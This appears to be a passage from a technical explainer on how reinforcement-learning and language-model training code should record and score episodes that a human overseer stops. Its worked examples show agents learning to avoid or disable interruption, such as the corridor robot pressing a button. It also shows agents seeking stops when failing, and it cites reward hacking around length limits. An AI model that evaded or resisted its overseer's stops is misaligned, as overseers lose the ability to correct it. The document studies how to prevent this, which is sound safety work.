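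Relabelling every ending as truncated isn't a safe fallback, because the code would also bootstrap from real endings, such as the goal at the end of the corridor. No stored step leads out of the goal, so the network has never been trained towards a target for it, and its estimate of the goal's value could be anything.

Changing the flag also isn't enough if the dataset stores the start of the next episode as the successor state. Re-running the last action in a simulator may recover the true final state. On a real robot, that state is probably lost unless a separate sensor log exists.

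Relabelling works well when the final states are intact. In the corridor, the critic can relearn from old trips alone that going straight is worth 9, even if the robot has been taking the detour for weeks.

Gymnasium's two flags are enough to compute a target, but they don't record that a person was involved. Towers and colleagues point to Minari, a companion library that defines a standard format for offline datasets. In any format, four additional entries for each episode ending would make later repairs possible. These entries follow from what the targets require and aren't an established standard.

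| Entry | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| who ended the episode | operator, rain monitor, time limit, software fault | separating an overseer's stops from other endings |
| when | signal at step 41, power off at step 42 | finding the last state before the stop altered anything |
| why | rain | deciding whether the stop expressed disapproval |
| had the task itself ended? | no | setting the terminated flag |

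The last entry matters most when an intervention and the episode's own ending fall on the same step. Pronovost and colleagues simulated overseers who reacted up to 64 steps late, and if the episode ended during the delay, the researchers placed the intervention on its final step. If the log recorded only "stopped by overseer", a programmer would bootstrap from that step's final state even though the spacecraft had already landed or crashed.

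The dataset should also keep the task reward separate from any penalty for the stop, so that someone can remove the penalty later. For overrides, it needs to record both the proposed and the executed action.

### World models that predict when an episode ends

Some agents use replay data to train a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. The agent can then practise on imagined episodes. *DreamTest* (2026) lists the model's predictions as the next observations, rewards and the end of the episode. It also describes the recurrent model that Dreamer, a family of agents that learn this way, uses. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, which trains its model on recorded video and actions and later improves its policy entirely inside that model.

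A common way to predict endings is to learn a probability c(s') that the episode continues after the agent reaches s'. The value of an imagined step is then

r + γ × c(s') × V(s')

If the overseer stops half of the arrivals at C and the training data label those stops terminal, the model learns that c(C) = 0.5, and going straight is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 in imagination. If the robot can sense the button, the model also learns that episodes always continue from C once the button is down, so the detour is worth 8.1. Q-learning with terminal labels gives the same values. Unlike the Q-learning agent, this one can assemble the detour from pieces of separate episodes and rehearse it in imagination before the real robot has ever made the whole trip, so an operator who watches for button presses during training might see very few.

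The code has to train c on the terminated flag alone. If it uses a flag that marks the last step of every episode, the model will learn to treat stops as terminations even when the buffer labels them correctly. *DreamTest*'s term "episode termination" could describe either flag, so anyone who adds stops to such a system should check which one the code uses.

With correct labels, a world model must predict more than an ordinary critic does. Bootstrapping at C requires only one number, V(C), but an imagined episode that continues past C requires a prediction of everything that follows. The model can learn this from episodes that reached C and that the overseer allowed to continue. If there were none, the model will still produce a continuation, but without data to support it.

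The model could also predict stops separately from endings. *DreamTest*, which uses a world model to look for situations where a trained agent fails, already predicts termination and failure as separate outputs. A predicted stop rate could be useful to an operator, provided it isn't used to calculate the value of an imagined step.

A world model trained on mislabelled stops takes longer to repair than a buffer, because the error is also in the network's weights. After correcting the flags, the programmer has to retrain the continuation predictor on the stored data and then retrain the policy inside the corrected model. Neither step requires new data from the robot if the buffer still holds enough unstopped trips through C.

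## Training without a value function, including language-model agents

Some algorithms have no critic. REINFORCE, the simplest of them, updates the policy after a run finishes. For each action, it adds up the discounted rewards that followed and subtracts a baseline, such as the average return of recent runs. If the result is positive, it makes the action more likely. When an overseer stops a run, the later rewards are missing and there is no value estimate V(s') to replace them. Correctly flagging the run as truncated therefore helps only if the programmer also decides what to do with the unfinished run.

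If the programmer does nothing, the stop has the same effect as a terminal label. When the corridor robot is stopped on half of its arrivals at C, it again learns to press the button.

The same problem affects language-model agents, which write text, run commands and read the results until they submit an answer. An automatic check then scores the whole run, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, describe PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) as the dominant methods for training such agents, GRPO especially. GRPO replaces the critic with a comparison between several attempts at the same task:

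advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

GRPO gives the same advantage to every token the model wrote during an attempt. The penalty for a stop therefore applies in full even to the agent's first command, whereas with GAE it fades as it passes back to earlier actions.

The programmer can score a stopped run as zero, leave it out of training, let it resume later, or estimate how it would have ended.

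### Eight attempts at one task

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task. Four succeed, two fail, and an overseer stops the other two.

| Treatment of the stopped runs | Success | Failure | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| score them 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| count them as 0 in the mean, but don't train on them | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| leave them out of both | 0.71 | −1.41 | 0 |
| give them the average score of the other six | 0.82 | −1.63 | 0 |
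| give them an estimated score of 0.75 | 0.76 | −1.68 | 0.15 |

In the first row, the stop counts as a wrong answer. This becomes more harmful as the agent improves. If all six finished attempts had succeeded, each would have an advantage of 0.58 and each stopped run would have −1.73, so the only thing the agent could learn from the group is to avoid being stopped. Pu and colleagues give the advantage of a failure as −√(k/(n − k)), with k successes in n attempts. In a group of 32, the size they use, one stopped run among 31 successes would have an advantage of −5.6.

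*Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) uses the compromise in the second row for some abnormal runs, to keep the group size fixed. It removes the direct penalty, but the advantages of the six finished runs add up to 2 instead of 0. Finished runs are reinforced on average and stopped runs aren't, so the policy still shifts towards behavior that avoids a stop. Leaving the stopped runs out of the mean as well brings the sum back to 0.

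Filling in the average is not equivalent to leaving the scores out. *iCoder-27B* (2026), which describes the training of a coding model, points out that the added scores leave the mean unchanged but shrink the standard deviation, which inflates the other advantages. Here they grow by about 15%.

### What leaving a run out still changes

Leaving out stopped runs isn't fully neutral, because the agent learns less from actions that are often interrupted. Suppose the corridor robot trains with REINFORCE and a fixed baseline of 6. Each unstopped straight trip pushes the policy towards going straight by 9 − 6 = 3. Half of the straight trips are stopped and contribute nothing, so the average push per attempt is 1.5. The detour gets a push of 8.1 − 6 = 2.1 every time, so the policy shifts towards the button even though going straight is better.

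With a baseline of 0, leaving a run out has the same effect as scoring it zero, since a return of 0 produces no update. A higher baseline helps, and above 7.2 training reinforces the straight route more strongly than the other. If the baseline is the average return of the finished trips, a robot that starts by choosing the two routes equally often learns the right one. GRPO's group mean works this way, but on a hard task most attempts fail and the mean is low. Two equally good approaches can then become more common at very different rates if the overseer watches only one of them.

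A second distortion comes from runs that are going badly. In the third row of the table, an attempt that is bound to fail has an advantage of −1.41 if it finishes and 0 if the overseer stops it. An attempt that is bound to succeed loses 0.71 if it is stopped. This gives the agent an incentive to avoid stops when it is doing well and seek them when it is doing badly. Bootstrapping from an accurate critic wouldn't have this effect, because the critic would give the hopeless run a value near 0, so being stopped would be no better than failing.

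A programmer could compensate by giving more weight to the runs that finish. If the overseer stops half of the straight trips, counting each remaining one twice restores the push of 3. *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) speeds up training by dropping uninformative attempts, then corrects for the omissions with this kind of reweighting, called importance sampling. Accuracy stayed within 0.37% of ordinary GRPO's, and training ran about 1.6 times as fast. But that algorithm chooses which attempts to drop, whereas a programmer would have to estimate how likely an overseer was to stop each run, given what the agent was doing. If the overseer always stops a certain kind of run, no finished runs of that kind remain to reweight.

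### Experiments with length and time limits

The closest experiments concern runs that hit a limit on length, time or number of steps. None of them involves an overseer.

*DAPO* (2025) describes an open-source system for training language models to reason. The researchers started from a version of GRPO that penalised answers for exceeding the maximum length. They suspected that this punished sound reasoning just for being long, so they removed overlong answers from the loss, which they call overlong filtering. The score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 30 to 36. The final system also includes a penalty that grows as an answer nears the limit, and the score rose from 38 to 41 when they added it. Both gains come from a table in which each change builds on the previous ones, so they might differ if the changes were made in another order.

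Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) extended the filter to a software-repair agent, removing runs that reached the maximum context length, the step limit or a 20-minute timeout. A plot for a 14-billion-parameter model shows that this prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. The filter helped partly by removing undeserved successes, which has little to do with fairness to unfinished runs. An agent may stumble on a correct fix, keep editing files at random and still pass the tests when time runs out, and Together AI argues that rewarding such runs teaches the random editing.

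The most direct comparison is in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which tested the first three options in the table above on a 7-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems. At the start of training, about 40% of the model's answers exceeded the limit of 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

When the code scored overlong answers as zero, the model quickly learned to stay within the limit. For roughly the first 100 steps, staying within the limit accounted for most of the gain in reward, while accuracy on finished answers fell sharply. Some of that fall may have occurred because answers to harder problems became short enough to be counted. Even so, this is the best available evidence that a language model given a zero score for overlong answers can learn to avoid being cut off before it learns to do the task better.

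When the code left overlong answers out completely, accuracy on finished answers rose, but a larger share of answers ran over the limit and overall accuracy fell. The report calls this "a form of reward hacking". It is also as one would expect from the −1.41 and 0 in the table, since an answer that is going wrong does better by never finishing. Counting overlong answers in the mean without training on them gave results in between. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, which few answers reached, all three versions were equally accurate, and the final model used no filter.

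*VL Norm* (2025) also found that overlong filtering didn't help on a number puzzle and produced the longest answers of the methods compared, probably because overlong answers carried no penalty.

*DeepSWE*'s result didn't carry over to *SWE-Master* (2026), another software-repair agent. About 20% of its early runs used up their budget, often because the agent kept writing and rerunning tests without submitting anything. Training eventually collapsed whether these runs were scored as zero or handled with the filter. The researchers attribute the difference from *DeepSWE* to harder data and their model's extensive prior training on example solutions. They tested the code left by the unfinished runs and found that 24.3% of those runs had already solved the problem. Training was stable after they switched to submitting the code automatically when the budget ran out and giving it half the normal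 reward.

These results don't show which treatment is best for an overseer's stops. The developers wanted models to learn to finish within a length limit, and a zero score can be a good choice for that. The same treatment fails if a model learns to finish before an overseer can step in. Length is also easier for a model to control than a human's decision to intervene.

No published study seems to have varied how a language-model agent's training scores interruptions by an overseer. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests into recorded conversations and tests how already trained agents respond.

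### Failures the agent didn't cause

Server crashes are closer to an overseer's stop in one respect, since the programmer doesn't want the agent to learn from them. Pu and colleagues trained an agent that operates simulated everyday apps by writing code. If the agent causes its own run to end, for example by writing an infinite loop, the run scores 0. If a server fault ends the run, Pu and colleagues remove it before calculating the group mean. The AI agent that led the development work in *iCoder-27B* adopted a similar rule after finding that the model was learning from infrastructure failures as if it had caused them.

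Pu and colleagues' scores had stalled near 47% of tasks completed, but comparable training reached 73 to 74% once the servers were stable. They can't say how much of the improvement came from removing the faulty runs and how much from having fewer faults. They also didn't record how many runs they removed or test the effect of scoring them 0 instead.

*Singularity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build other agents, includes a case in which cancelled runs entered training as failures. A faulty set-up cancelled 224 of 455 runs, and 26 of the 72 runs used for training were cancelled runs scored as zero. The model solved 33 software problems before training and 9 after. The training data had other faults, including missing tool outputs, so the zeros may have contributed little to the drop.

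An overseer's stop doesn't fit either of Pu and colleagues' two categories. Like a server crash, it comes from outside the task, but like an infinite loop, it usually results from what the agent did. Removing episodes that crashed at random reduces the amount of data, while removing episodes that an overseer stopped also changes which kinds of behaviour remain in it.

*TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside stop that also depends on the run. Its scheduler ends a slow attempt once enough others in its group have finished, and leaves the partial text out of the loss. Over 300 training steps, the reward was comparable to that from training without these stops. This is mildly reassuring about leaving stopped runs out of the loss, although an overseer would stop runs for their content rather than their slowness.

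### Resuming the run or estimating its end

If the run can continue later, training can use its real score instead of a substitute. Language-model developers already pause long runs to save time. *APRIL* (2025) traces the term for this, "partial rollout", to the technical report on Kimi k1.5, a language model trained by saving unfinished answers and continuing them in a later step. *Belayer* (2026) saves the text of a run every 256 tokens so that the run can resume after a fault.

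By the time a run resumes, training has changed the policy, so the first part of the run comes from an older version. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) applies a correction for this. A short delay may not matter much. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) stopped the main process once 95% of the tasks were done and used a separate process to finish the rest. It used these late runs up to five training steps out of date and reported no loss of performance.

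Resuming after an overseer's stop is harder. The text is easy to save, but the agent may also have changed files, started programs or sent messages, so the programmer needs a copy of the whole environment from the moment of the stop. If the overseer stepped in because the next command was dangerous, the run can continue only in an isolated copy, much as Riedl and Harrison's agent continued in a simulation. The programmer should also resume all the stopped runs or a random sample of them, because if the overseer lets only the promising ones continue, the failures will again be missing from the data.

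With such a copy, the programmer can also continue the same run several times and average the scores. If three of four continuations succeed, the stopped run gets 0.75, as in the last row of the table. This estimates V(s') without a critic, but it requires generating the rest of the run four times.

A learned estimate takes less compute. When the only reward is a score of 0 or 1 at the end and there is no discounting, the value of an unfinished run is its chance of success, which a separate model could predict. The main obstacle is accuracy. *SWE-Master* trained a model to predict whether a finished piece of code would pass its tests, and used it to choose between solutions after training. Its predictions were right 78% of the time. Judging a half-finished run should be harder. In GRPO, an error in the estimate also shifts the group mean, which affects the other attempts. According to Pu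 and colleagues, some developers of large agents still use PPO-style training. Where that includes a critic, they can bootstrap at a stop in the usual way.

*SWE-Master* automatically submits the unfinished work when a run reaches its limits, which requires no prediction. To use this method for an overseer's stop, the programmer would no longer halve the reward, since that is a penalty for running out of time. But the tests measure only what the agent had completed, so a run stopped one edit away from success still scores 0, and the agent keeps some incentive to avoid being stopped before it has finished.

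## How stops change which states the agent learns from

Labeling a stopped step as truncated gives the right target only if the critic's value estimate for the reached state is accurate. The critic learns that value from runs that continue from the state, and every stop removes one of them. An agent can therefore learn to avoid its overseer even when the code labels every transition correctly.

The loss of data from later states grows quickly when an overseer watches many cells in a row. Suppose ten consecutive cells lie between the robot and its reward, and the overseer stops half of the runs that reach each cell. A run gets past all ten with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Out of 10,000 runs, about 5,000 get past the first cell, 310 get past the fifth and 10 get past the tenth.

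Bootstrapping makes this problem less severe. The robot steps into the tenth cell about once in 512 runs, and that step is useful even if the overseer then stops the robot, because its target includes the tenth cell's value. The robot takes about 1,024 runs to reach the reward for the first time. With one-step updates, the reward's first effect on the value estimates then takes about 512 more runs to move back one cell, 256 to move back another, and so on, reaching the start after roughly 2,000 runs in total. A replay buffer can speed this up by resampling old steps. An algorithm without a critic, such as REINFORCE, needs complete runs, which occur about once in every 1,024.

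### A state where the overseer always steps in

Now suppose that the overseer stops the robot whenever it reaches C in the corridor, unless the button is down, and that the robot can sense the button. C with the button up and C with the button down are then different states. The robot learns that C is worth 10 when the button is down. It never takes a step out of C with the button up, so that state keeps its initial value.

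| Initial value of the always-stopped state | Straight, if every arrival is stopped | Straight, if a light precedes every stop | Detour over the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 6.75 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 18 | 13.5 | 8.1 |

With an initial value of 0, the robot heads for the button. If the initial value is 20, the target is 18, so the robot goes straight on and the overseer stops it every time. High initial values are usually harmless because the agent visits the state, earns less than the estimate and lowers it. Here the stops prevent that correction, so any initial value above 9 keeps the robot on the straight route permanently.

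If the robot couldn't sense the button, its trips across the button would teach it that C is worth 10, which would also correct its estimate of the straight route's value. The problem arises only when the agent can distinguish the situation where it is always stopped from the others.

A stop probability slightly below 1 removes the problem in theory, but the correction can take a long time, which is an extreme case of a critic that lags behind. Suppose the overseer lets 1% of arrivals through and each one moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 10. Starting from 0, the estimate needs 22 visits to pass 9, or about 2,200 arrivals. If the robot prefers the detour in the meantime and goes straight on only one trip in twenty, those arrivals take about 44,000 episodes.

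### A warning light before each stop

An overseer who stops only half of the arrivals at C can still keep the robot from learning the value of a state. Suppose a light that the robot can see comes on at C just before every stop and at no other time. The overseer then always steps in when the light is on, so the robot's estimate for the lit state stays at its initial value. Half of the straight trips have a target of 9, and the other half have a target of 0.9 times that initial value. If the initial value is 0, the average target is 4.5, the same as a terminal label would give. The robot presses the button unless the initial value is above 8.

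In a neural network, training on other states also moves the estimate for the lit state. If the network gives little weight to the light, the value of 10 will carry over from the unlit state. But nothing guarantees this, since no target for the lit state moves the estimate towards the right number.

In the warehouse, rain can signal that the robot is about to be stopped. If the human fetches the robot whenever it rains, and the robot can see the rain, it has never carried a box in wet weather. Its estimate of 6.4 for being outside comes only from dry trips and may not hold in the rain.

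A programmer can solve the problem of the light by removing it from the robot's inputs, because the robot then uses the value it learned from unlit visits in both cases. Removing rain from the inputs is riskier, because rain may slow the work or make the floor slippery, and a value learned in dry weather would then be wrong in the rain.

Orseau and Armstrong keep θ, their cap on how reliably a pressed button takes effect, below 1 during training because of the always-stopped case. In the light example, the light must sometimes come on without a stop following. Turning it on less often wouldn't help, because the robot would still never act in the lit state.

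They give two schedules for raising θ. In the first, the agent ignores the button on its nth visit to a state with probability c'/√n, where c' is at most 1. If c' = 1 and somebody presses the button on every visit, the agent would ignore about 2,000 of the first million presses, and by the end it would be ignoring one press in 1,000. In the second, the probability is c'/log(t), where t is the number of steps so far. With c' = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues use similar schedules for several agents and acknowledge that θ rises very slowly. They expect that faster schedules could work in practice, because these ones allow for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step.

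### When some runs do get through

Even when every state appears in the data, a neural network usually fits the states it sees often better than the rest. Suppose the critic can't distinguish C, worth 10, from a similar-looking cell worth 2, and the robot reaches both equally often. Without stops, the shared estimate settles at 6. If the overseer stops half of the arrivals at C, the data contain half as many steps out of C, and the estimate falls to about 4.7. This lowers the estimated value of the straight route, even though every label is correct. El Mhamdi and colleagues raise a related concern, that a network may overfit the states that interruptions push the agents into.

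The agent also gets less practice in states beyond the stop. *Bad Habits* (2023) describes how an agent's own behaviour limits what it observes, so it can learn habits that work only along its usual path. A person might similarly flip the light switch on leaving a room without checking whether the light is on. These habits can fail when something forces the agent off that path. If an overseer regularly stops a robot at a doorway, the robot's usual path ends there. If nobody stops it one day, it may pass through the doorway and act on habits it learned on the near side.

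This lack of practice can also give the robot a reason to avoid the stop. Suppose the robot must choose between two doors at C, one leading to a reward of 10 and the other to nothing. Until it has practised, it chooses at random and earns 5 on average, so an accurate critic will value C at 5 and the straight route at 4.5. If the robot practises mostly with the button down, and the skill doesn't transfer, the detour is worth more than the straight route. A better critic wouldn't change this, because the robot earns only 5 from C with the button up.

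### How deleting episodes biases the sample

Deleting interrupted episodes makes the remaining data misrepresent what an action leads to, which is a different problem from having too little data. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, cited in Orseau and Armstrong's first footnote, gives an example in which deletion raises the apparent value of action a from 1/3 to 2/3, above the 1/2 for action b.

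In that example, action a leads to an intermediate state, and the agent then moves to either a good state or a poor one, regardless of what it does there. Deleting the episodes that the overseer interrupts in the poor state also deletes the steps that led into that state, so in the remaining data the intermediate state always leads to the good one.

El Mhamdi and colleagues describe the bias in general terms. If an action leads to state y with probability P(y), and the programmer deletes a fraction p(y) of the steps that end there, then y appears in the remaining data with probability

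P(y)(1 − p(y)) / Σ P(z)(1 − p(z))

where the sum covers all the states z to which the action can lead. If p is the same for all of them, it cancels and the only cost is less data. If the overseer interrupts in only one of them, that state looks rarer than it is and the others look more common. At p = 1, it seems unreachable.

The bias can occur even if the overseer doesn't interrupt every visit to the poor state. The numbers in the post would fit a case where the good and poor states are equally likely and the poor one earns nothing. If the overseer interrupts a fraction p of the visits to the poor state, the estimate for the intermediate state is (2/3)/(2 − p), which exceeds 1/2 when p is above 2/3. More training doesn't reduce this error, though it would eventually fix errors caused by too few visits to a state.

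Keeping the interrupted step and labelling it truncated removes the selection bias by restoring the right mix of outcomes. But if the overseer interrupts every visit to the poor state, the agent never experiences what follows it, so the state's estimated value stays at its initial value. Ignoring discounting, an initial value above 1/3 would make action a look better than b again.

### An experiment with false stops

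Pronovost and colleagues measured the effect of lost experience in Lunar Lander, labelling stops as truncations. Besides the simulated expert's usual stops for poor actions, they added false stops at random on steps where the learner had done nothing to justify one. They expressed the rate of false stops as the share of successful flights of average length that would include at least one. They then tested the trained policies without an overseer.

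| Flights that would meet a false stop | Flights that would get past halfway | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.99 |
| 40% | 77% | 0.97 |
| 80% | 45% | 0.92 |
| 90% | 32% | 0.91 |
| 95% | 22% | 0.85 |
| 98% | 14% | 0.78 |
| 99% | 10% | 0.61 |

(The middle column isn't a measurement. It follows from a constant chance of a false stop at every step and leaves out the justified stops.)

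The fall from 0.99 to 0.61 came from lost data, not learned avoidance. The false stops were random, so the learner couldn't avoid them by flying differently, and labeling them as truncations removed the hidden penalty. Pronovost and colleagues also attribute the fall to false stops hiding every later state in the episode. Training still ran for their standard 2.5 million steps, but more of those steps came from the start of a flight. At the highest false-stop rate, the same number of steps would contain about a twentieth as many complete flights.

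The opposite error did much less harm. The success rate was still 0.95 when the expert missed 99% of justified stops. Missed stops weaken the overseer's signal, but the learner still sees the rest of the flight.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of losing data. Every false stop also carried a reward of −1, so each step in the air brought a small average penalty, which gave the learner some reason to end the flight early. The result at the highest rate is also uncertain (±0.17). A comparison method with no pull towards the starting policy showed no clear trend, but its results varied too much to rule one out. On the other hand, the main learner started from a policy trained on recordings of expert flights, so it already had some knowledge of the later stages. An agent learning from scratch might do as badly with fewer false stops.

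Researchers can also mistake lost data for avoidance when they measure behaviour. Möhn, who posts on LessWrong as rmoehn, originally counted the time steps his cart spent on each side of the boundary. An uninterrupted cart's steps still count after it crosses the boundary, including any after it comes back, while an interrupted cart's episode ends at the crossing. Armstrong pointed out to him that the counts could therefore differ even if interruptions hadn't influenced the learner. Counting only the steps before the first crossing removes the problem.

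### Ending episodes after a human correction

Experience after an intervention isn't always worth collecting. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained two-armed robots to imitate people on tasks with several stages, such as putting a shirt on a hanger and hanging it up. When the robot is about to fail, a person takes control, moves it back to a familiar position and completes the current stage. The episode then ends, even if later stages remain.

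Hu and colleagues tested this last rule on a simulated assembly task. They dropped the requirement to move the robot back first, then either ended the episode after the correction or let the robot carry on. Performance improved faster for a given amount of human data when the episode ended. They suggest that a correction puts the robot into the next stage from a position it wouldn't have reached by itself. Practice from there uses up the data collection budget and may not help when the robot works alone. As the robot improves, it reaches the later stages unaided, and people can correct it there.

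This explanation is a hypothesis, and the comparison comes from one simulated task. The robots also learned by imitation, without rewards or a value function, so the result doesn't show whether an agent learns to avoid its overseer. It does suggest that later experience is most useful when it starts from states the agent would reach under its own policy. Hu and colleagues' robots eventually got that experience because they needed fewer corrections as training went on, but a robot that the overseer always stops at the same doorway would never get it.

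### Recovering the missing experience

A programmer can find the states most at risk by counting the stored steps that leave each state where the overseer has intervened. If a state has no such steps, the critic's estimate of its value isn't based on any direct experience, and that experience has to come from another source.

The most direct remedy is to leave some stops unenforced at random. Orseau and Armstrong decide this separately at each step, which works poorly over a long supervised stretch. If somebody presses the button at ten steps in a row and the agent ignores each press with probability 0.1, it gets through all ten steps once in ten billion attempts. Exempting 5% of episodes from start to finish would let it through in about 50 of every 1,000. The agent mustn't be able to detect the exemption, or it will learn about a different state in the exempt episodes, as happened with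 the button. The overseer will also sometimes have to let a mistake happen, which may be acceptable if the robot would only drop a box but not if it might hit someone.

Another option is to start some episodes beyond the stop. Someone could place the robot at C with the button up and the light on, and let it continue. The critic would learn the value of C from these episodes, and truncated labels would pass that value back to the straight route even if no run got past the overseer. But someone has to put the robot there, in a state similar to the one it would have arrived in. A robot standing still beyond a doorway may behave differently from one that came through at speed. This method also doesn't make the area beyond the stop any safer.

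Simulation avoids the physical danger, as in Riedl and Harrison's method of continuing an interrupted episode in a copy of the world. The robot will prefer the straight route only if the simulated value of C is above 9. If the simulated value is more than 10% below the true value, the robot will still go for the button. If the overseer always steps in at a state, there are no real continuations from that state to check the simulator against.

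The reweighting described above for whole runs also works on single steps and needs no new data. In the example with two similar-looking cells, it doubles the weight of the steps out of C and restores the shared estimate to 6. El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest a related method for replay, which draws observations more often from agents that have gone a long time without an interruption. They expect this to prevent the overfitting but don't test it.

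The main drawback of reweighting is noise. In the stretch of ten supervised cells, each run that gets through would count 1,024 times. Out of 10,000 runs, about 10 would get through, give or take 3, so chance alone could change the weighted total by about a third. An accident in one of those runs would also count 1,024 times. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* warns that off-policy Monte Carlo, which reweights whole episodes, has its own problems, but leaves the details to a later paper.

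## Treating a stop as feedback on behaviour

Many stops are prompted by bad behaviour, unlike the one in the warehouse, where the human fetched the robot because of the rain and the robot had done nothing wrong. When a safety driver takes the wheel because the car is drifting towards a cyclist, the car ought to learn from that, but a truncated label alone doesn't record that the car's behaviour was the problem.

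### Harm that never enters the data

Suppose the robot can either take a safe aisle to its reward, which is worth 8.1, or step onto a loading ramp. If it continued along the ramp, it would fall off the edge, which carries a penalty of 50 and ends the task. The overseer always stops it on the ramp.

As with any state where the overseer always steps in, the ramp's estimated value comes from what the network has learned about similar cells. If the ramp looks like a cell worth 10, the truncated target for stepping onto it is 9, although the correct value is −45. The robot then heads for the ramp in every episode and never earns anything because the overseer stops it there, and if the overseer leaves, the robot falls.

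With a terminal label, the target would be 0 and the robot would take the aisle. This is an advantage, but it depends on the value of the other options, because the 0 doesn't reflect how bad a fall would be. If the aisle were worth −2, the robot would take the ramp.

Leaving some stops unenforced would also correct the estimate, but only by letting the robot fall. If each observed outcome moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward that outcome, one fall lowers the ramp's value from 10 to 4 and the target to 3.6, well below the value of the aisle. If the reward function leaves out the harm that worried the overseer, the robot learns nothing even from a fall, and the stop is the only evidence that anything was wrong.

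When a stop expresses disapproval, the training code needs to record the disapproval somewhere, but not necessarily by recording that the task ended.

### Penalising the stop and cutting off the future

With an explicit penalty of size e, the target that Pronovost and colleagues use for a stopped step is

−e + γV(s')

(If the step also earned a task reward, that is added as usual.) In the corridor, where the robot earns 10 one step beyond C, the two decisions give four possible targets for a stopped arrival at C:

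| | Future kept (truncated) | Future cut off (terminal) |
|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 9 | 0 |
| penalty of 1 | 8 | −1 |

If the overseer stops half of the arrivals, a penalty of 1 lowers the average value of going straight by 0.5, and labelling the stops terminal lowers it by another 4.5. A programmer who chose the penalty and also labelled the stops terminal would get a total effect ten times larger than intended. The explicit penalty also stays the same size throughout training, while the hidden penalty from the terminal label changes.

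The terminal label can even weaken a penalty. Some methods give the agent no task reward, only a penalty for each intervention, so every value is zero or negative. Take a beginner that can expect about five more interventions. Ignoring discounting, its target at a stop is about −6 with a truncated label and −1 with a terminal one. Under the terminal label, an early stop is a cheap way out of the later penalties. (An algorithm that adds a bonus for varied actions can still have positive values, as probably happened in the zero-reward test on Lunar Lander.)

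### What existing methods penalise

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a human watch an agent learn Atari games, frame by frame, for about four and a half hours. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the human substituted a safe one and replaced the reward with a penalty. Play then continued, so these interventions were overrides. A classifier called the Blocker, trained on the human's decisions, took over supervision permanently.

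The code should store the penalty with the action the agent proposed. If it stored the penalty with the executed action, the agent would learn to avoid the human's safe choice. When the penalty is recorded correctly, the critic learns without a fall that driving forward from the ramp is bad, while turning back keeps its ordinary value.

Saunders and colleagues prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, where they chose catastrophes that were simple to recognise. But the trained Pong agent still proposed the forbidden move in about one episode in 80, despite the penalties. Freezing the network reduced this to about one in 300, and a frozen agent that always took its most probable action never proposed the move. They conclude that the agent kept forgetting, because once it stopped making the mistake, its recent data no longer contained the penalty. Penalised agents can therefore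 also fail once unsupervised, so the Blocker is never removed.

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a way to prevent catastrophes by pruning actions so that the agent can't take them. Pruning preserves the optimal policy and has little side effect on learning, but it prevents the harm only while it remains in place.

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) use interventions as the entire reward in *RLIF*. The agent's last action before an intervention gets −1 and everything else gets 0. The expert may take over for a few steps and then hand back control, so the episode continues. Luo and colleagues argue that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. A safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision gives a poor demonstration, but a car that learns to avoid such takeovers will stay out of the situation that led to them.

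This works only if the timing of interventions is informative. In one set of simulations, the expert usually stepped in when a separate value function rated its action as clearly better than the agent's. One agent learned to walk with a poor expert, which scored about 20 on a scale where a good policy scores 100. The agent reached 103 with these informed interventions, but only 19 when the expert intervened at random. With a strong expert, random interventions did almost as well as informed ones (107 against 109), so the timing can't have been the only source of learning there. The agents also trained on a small amount of starting data and could learn from the expert's recorded actions. In a test with a human operator, a real robot arm using the method learned in 20 minutes to insert a tightly fitting peg, with a success rate of 100%.

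Luo and colleagues replace this reward in their proofs with 1 for every step without an intervention and 0 otherwise. The two versions differ by a constant, which makes no difference if the task never ends but would matter a great deal if stops were terminal. At γ = 0.99, a terminal stop would reduce an otherwise faultless agent's return by 1 under the original reward and by 100 under the replacement.

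In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) penalise only the first step of a human takeover, because by the later steps the human has moved the car out of trouble. The penalty is 10 points, the same as for a collision. Their targets bootstrap through the whole takeover.

In their equations, though, the penalised step contains the human's action, because the car executed that action. The critic therefore learns a lower value for the correction itself. A separate term trains the policy to copy the human, so the policy comes to choose the penalised action in that state, and the critic's updates then also lower the value of whatever the car did before. Luo and colleagues' version is more direct because it penalises the agent's own last action.

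In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a robot hand with 16 joints learns to pick up objects and use a drawer, and an operator can take over by pressing a pedal. A world model predicts the probability of a takeover at the next step, and training penalises the policy for actions that make a takeover likely. The researchers keep this penalty out of the reward and the critic's targets so that the operator's habits don't change the estimated values. The model predicts real episode endings separately from takeovers.

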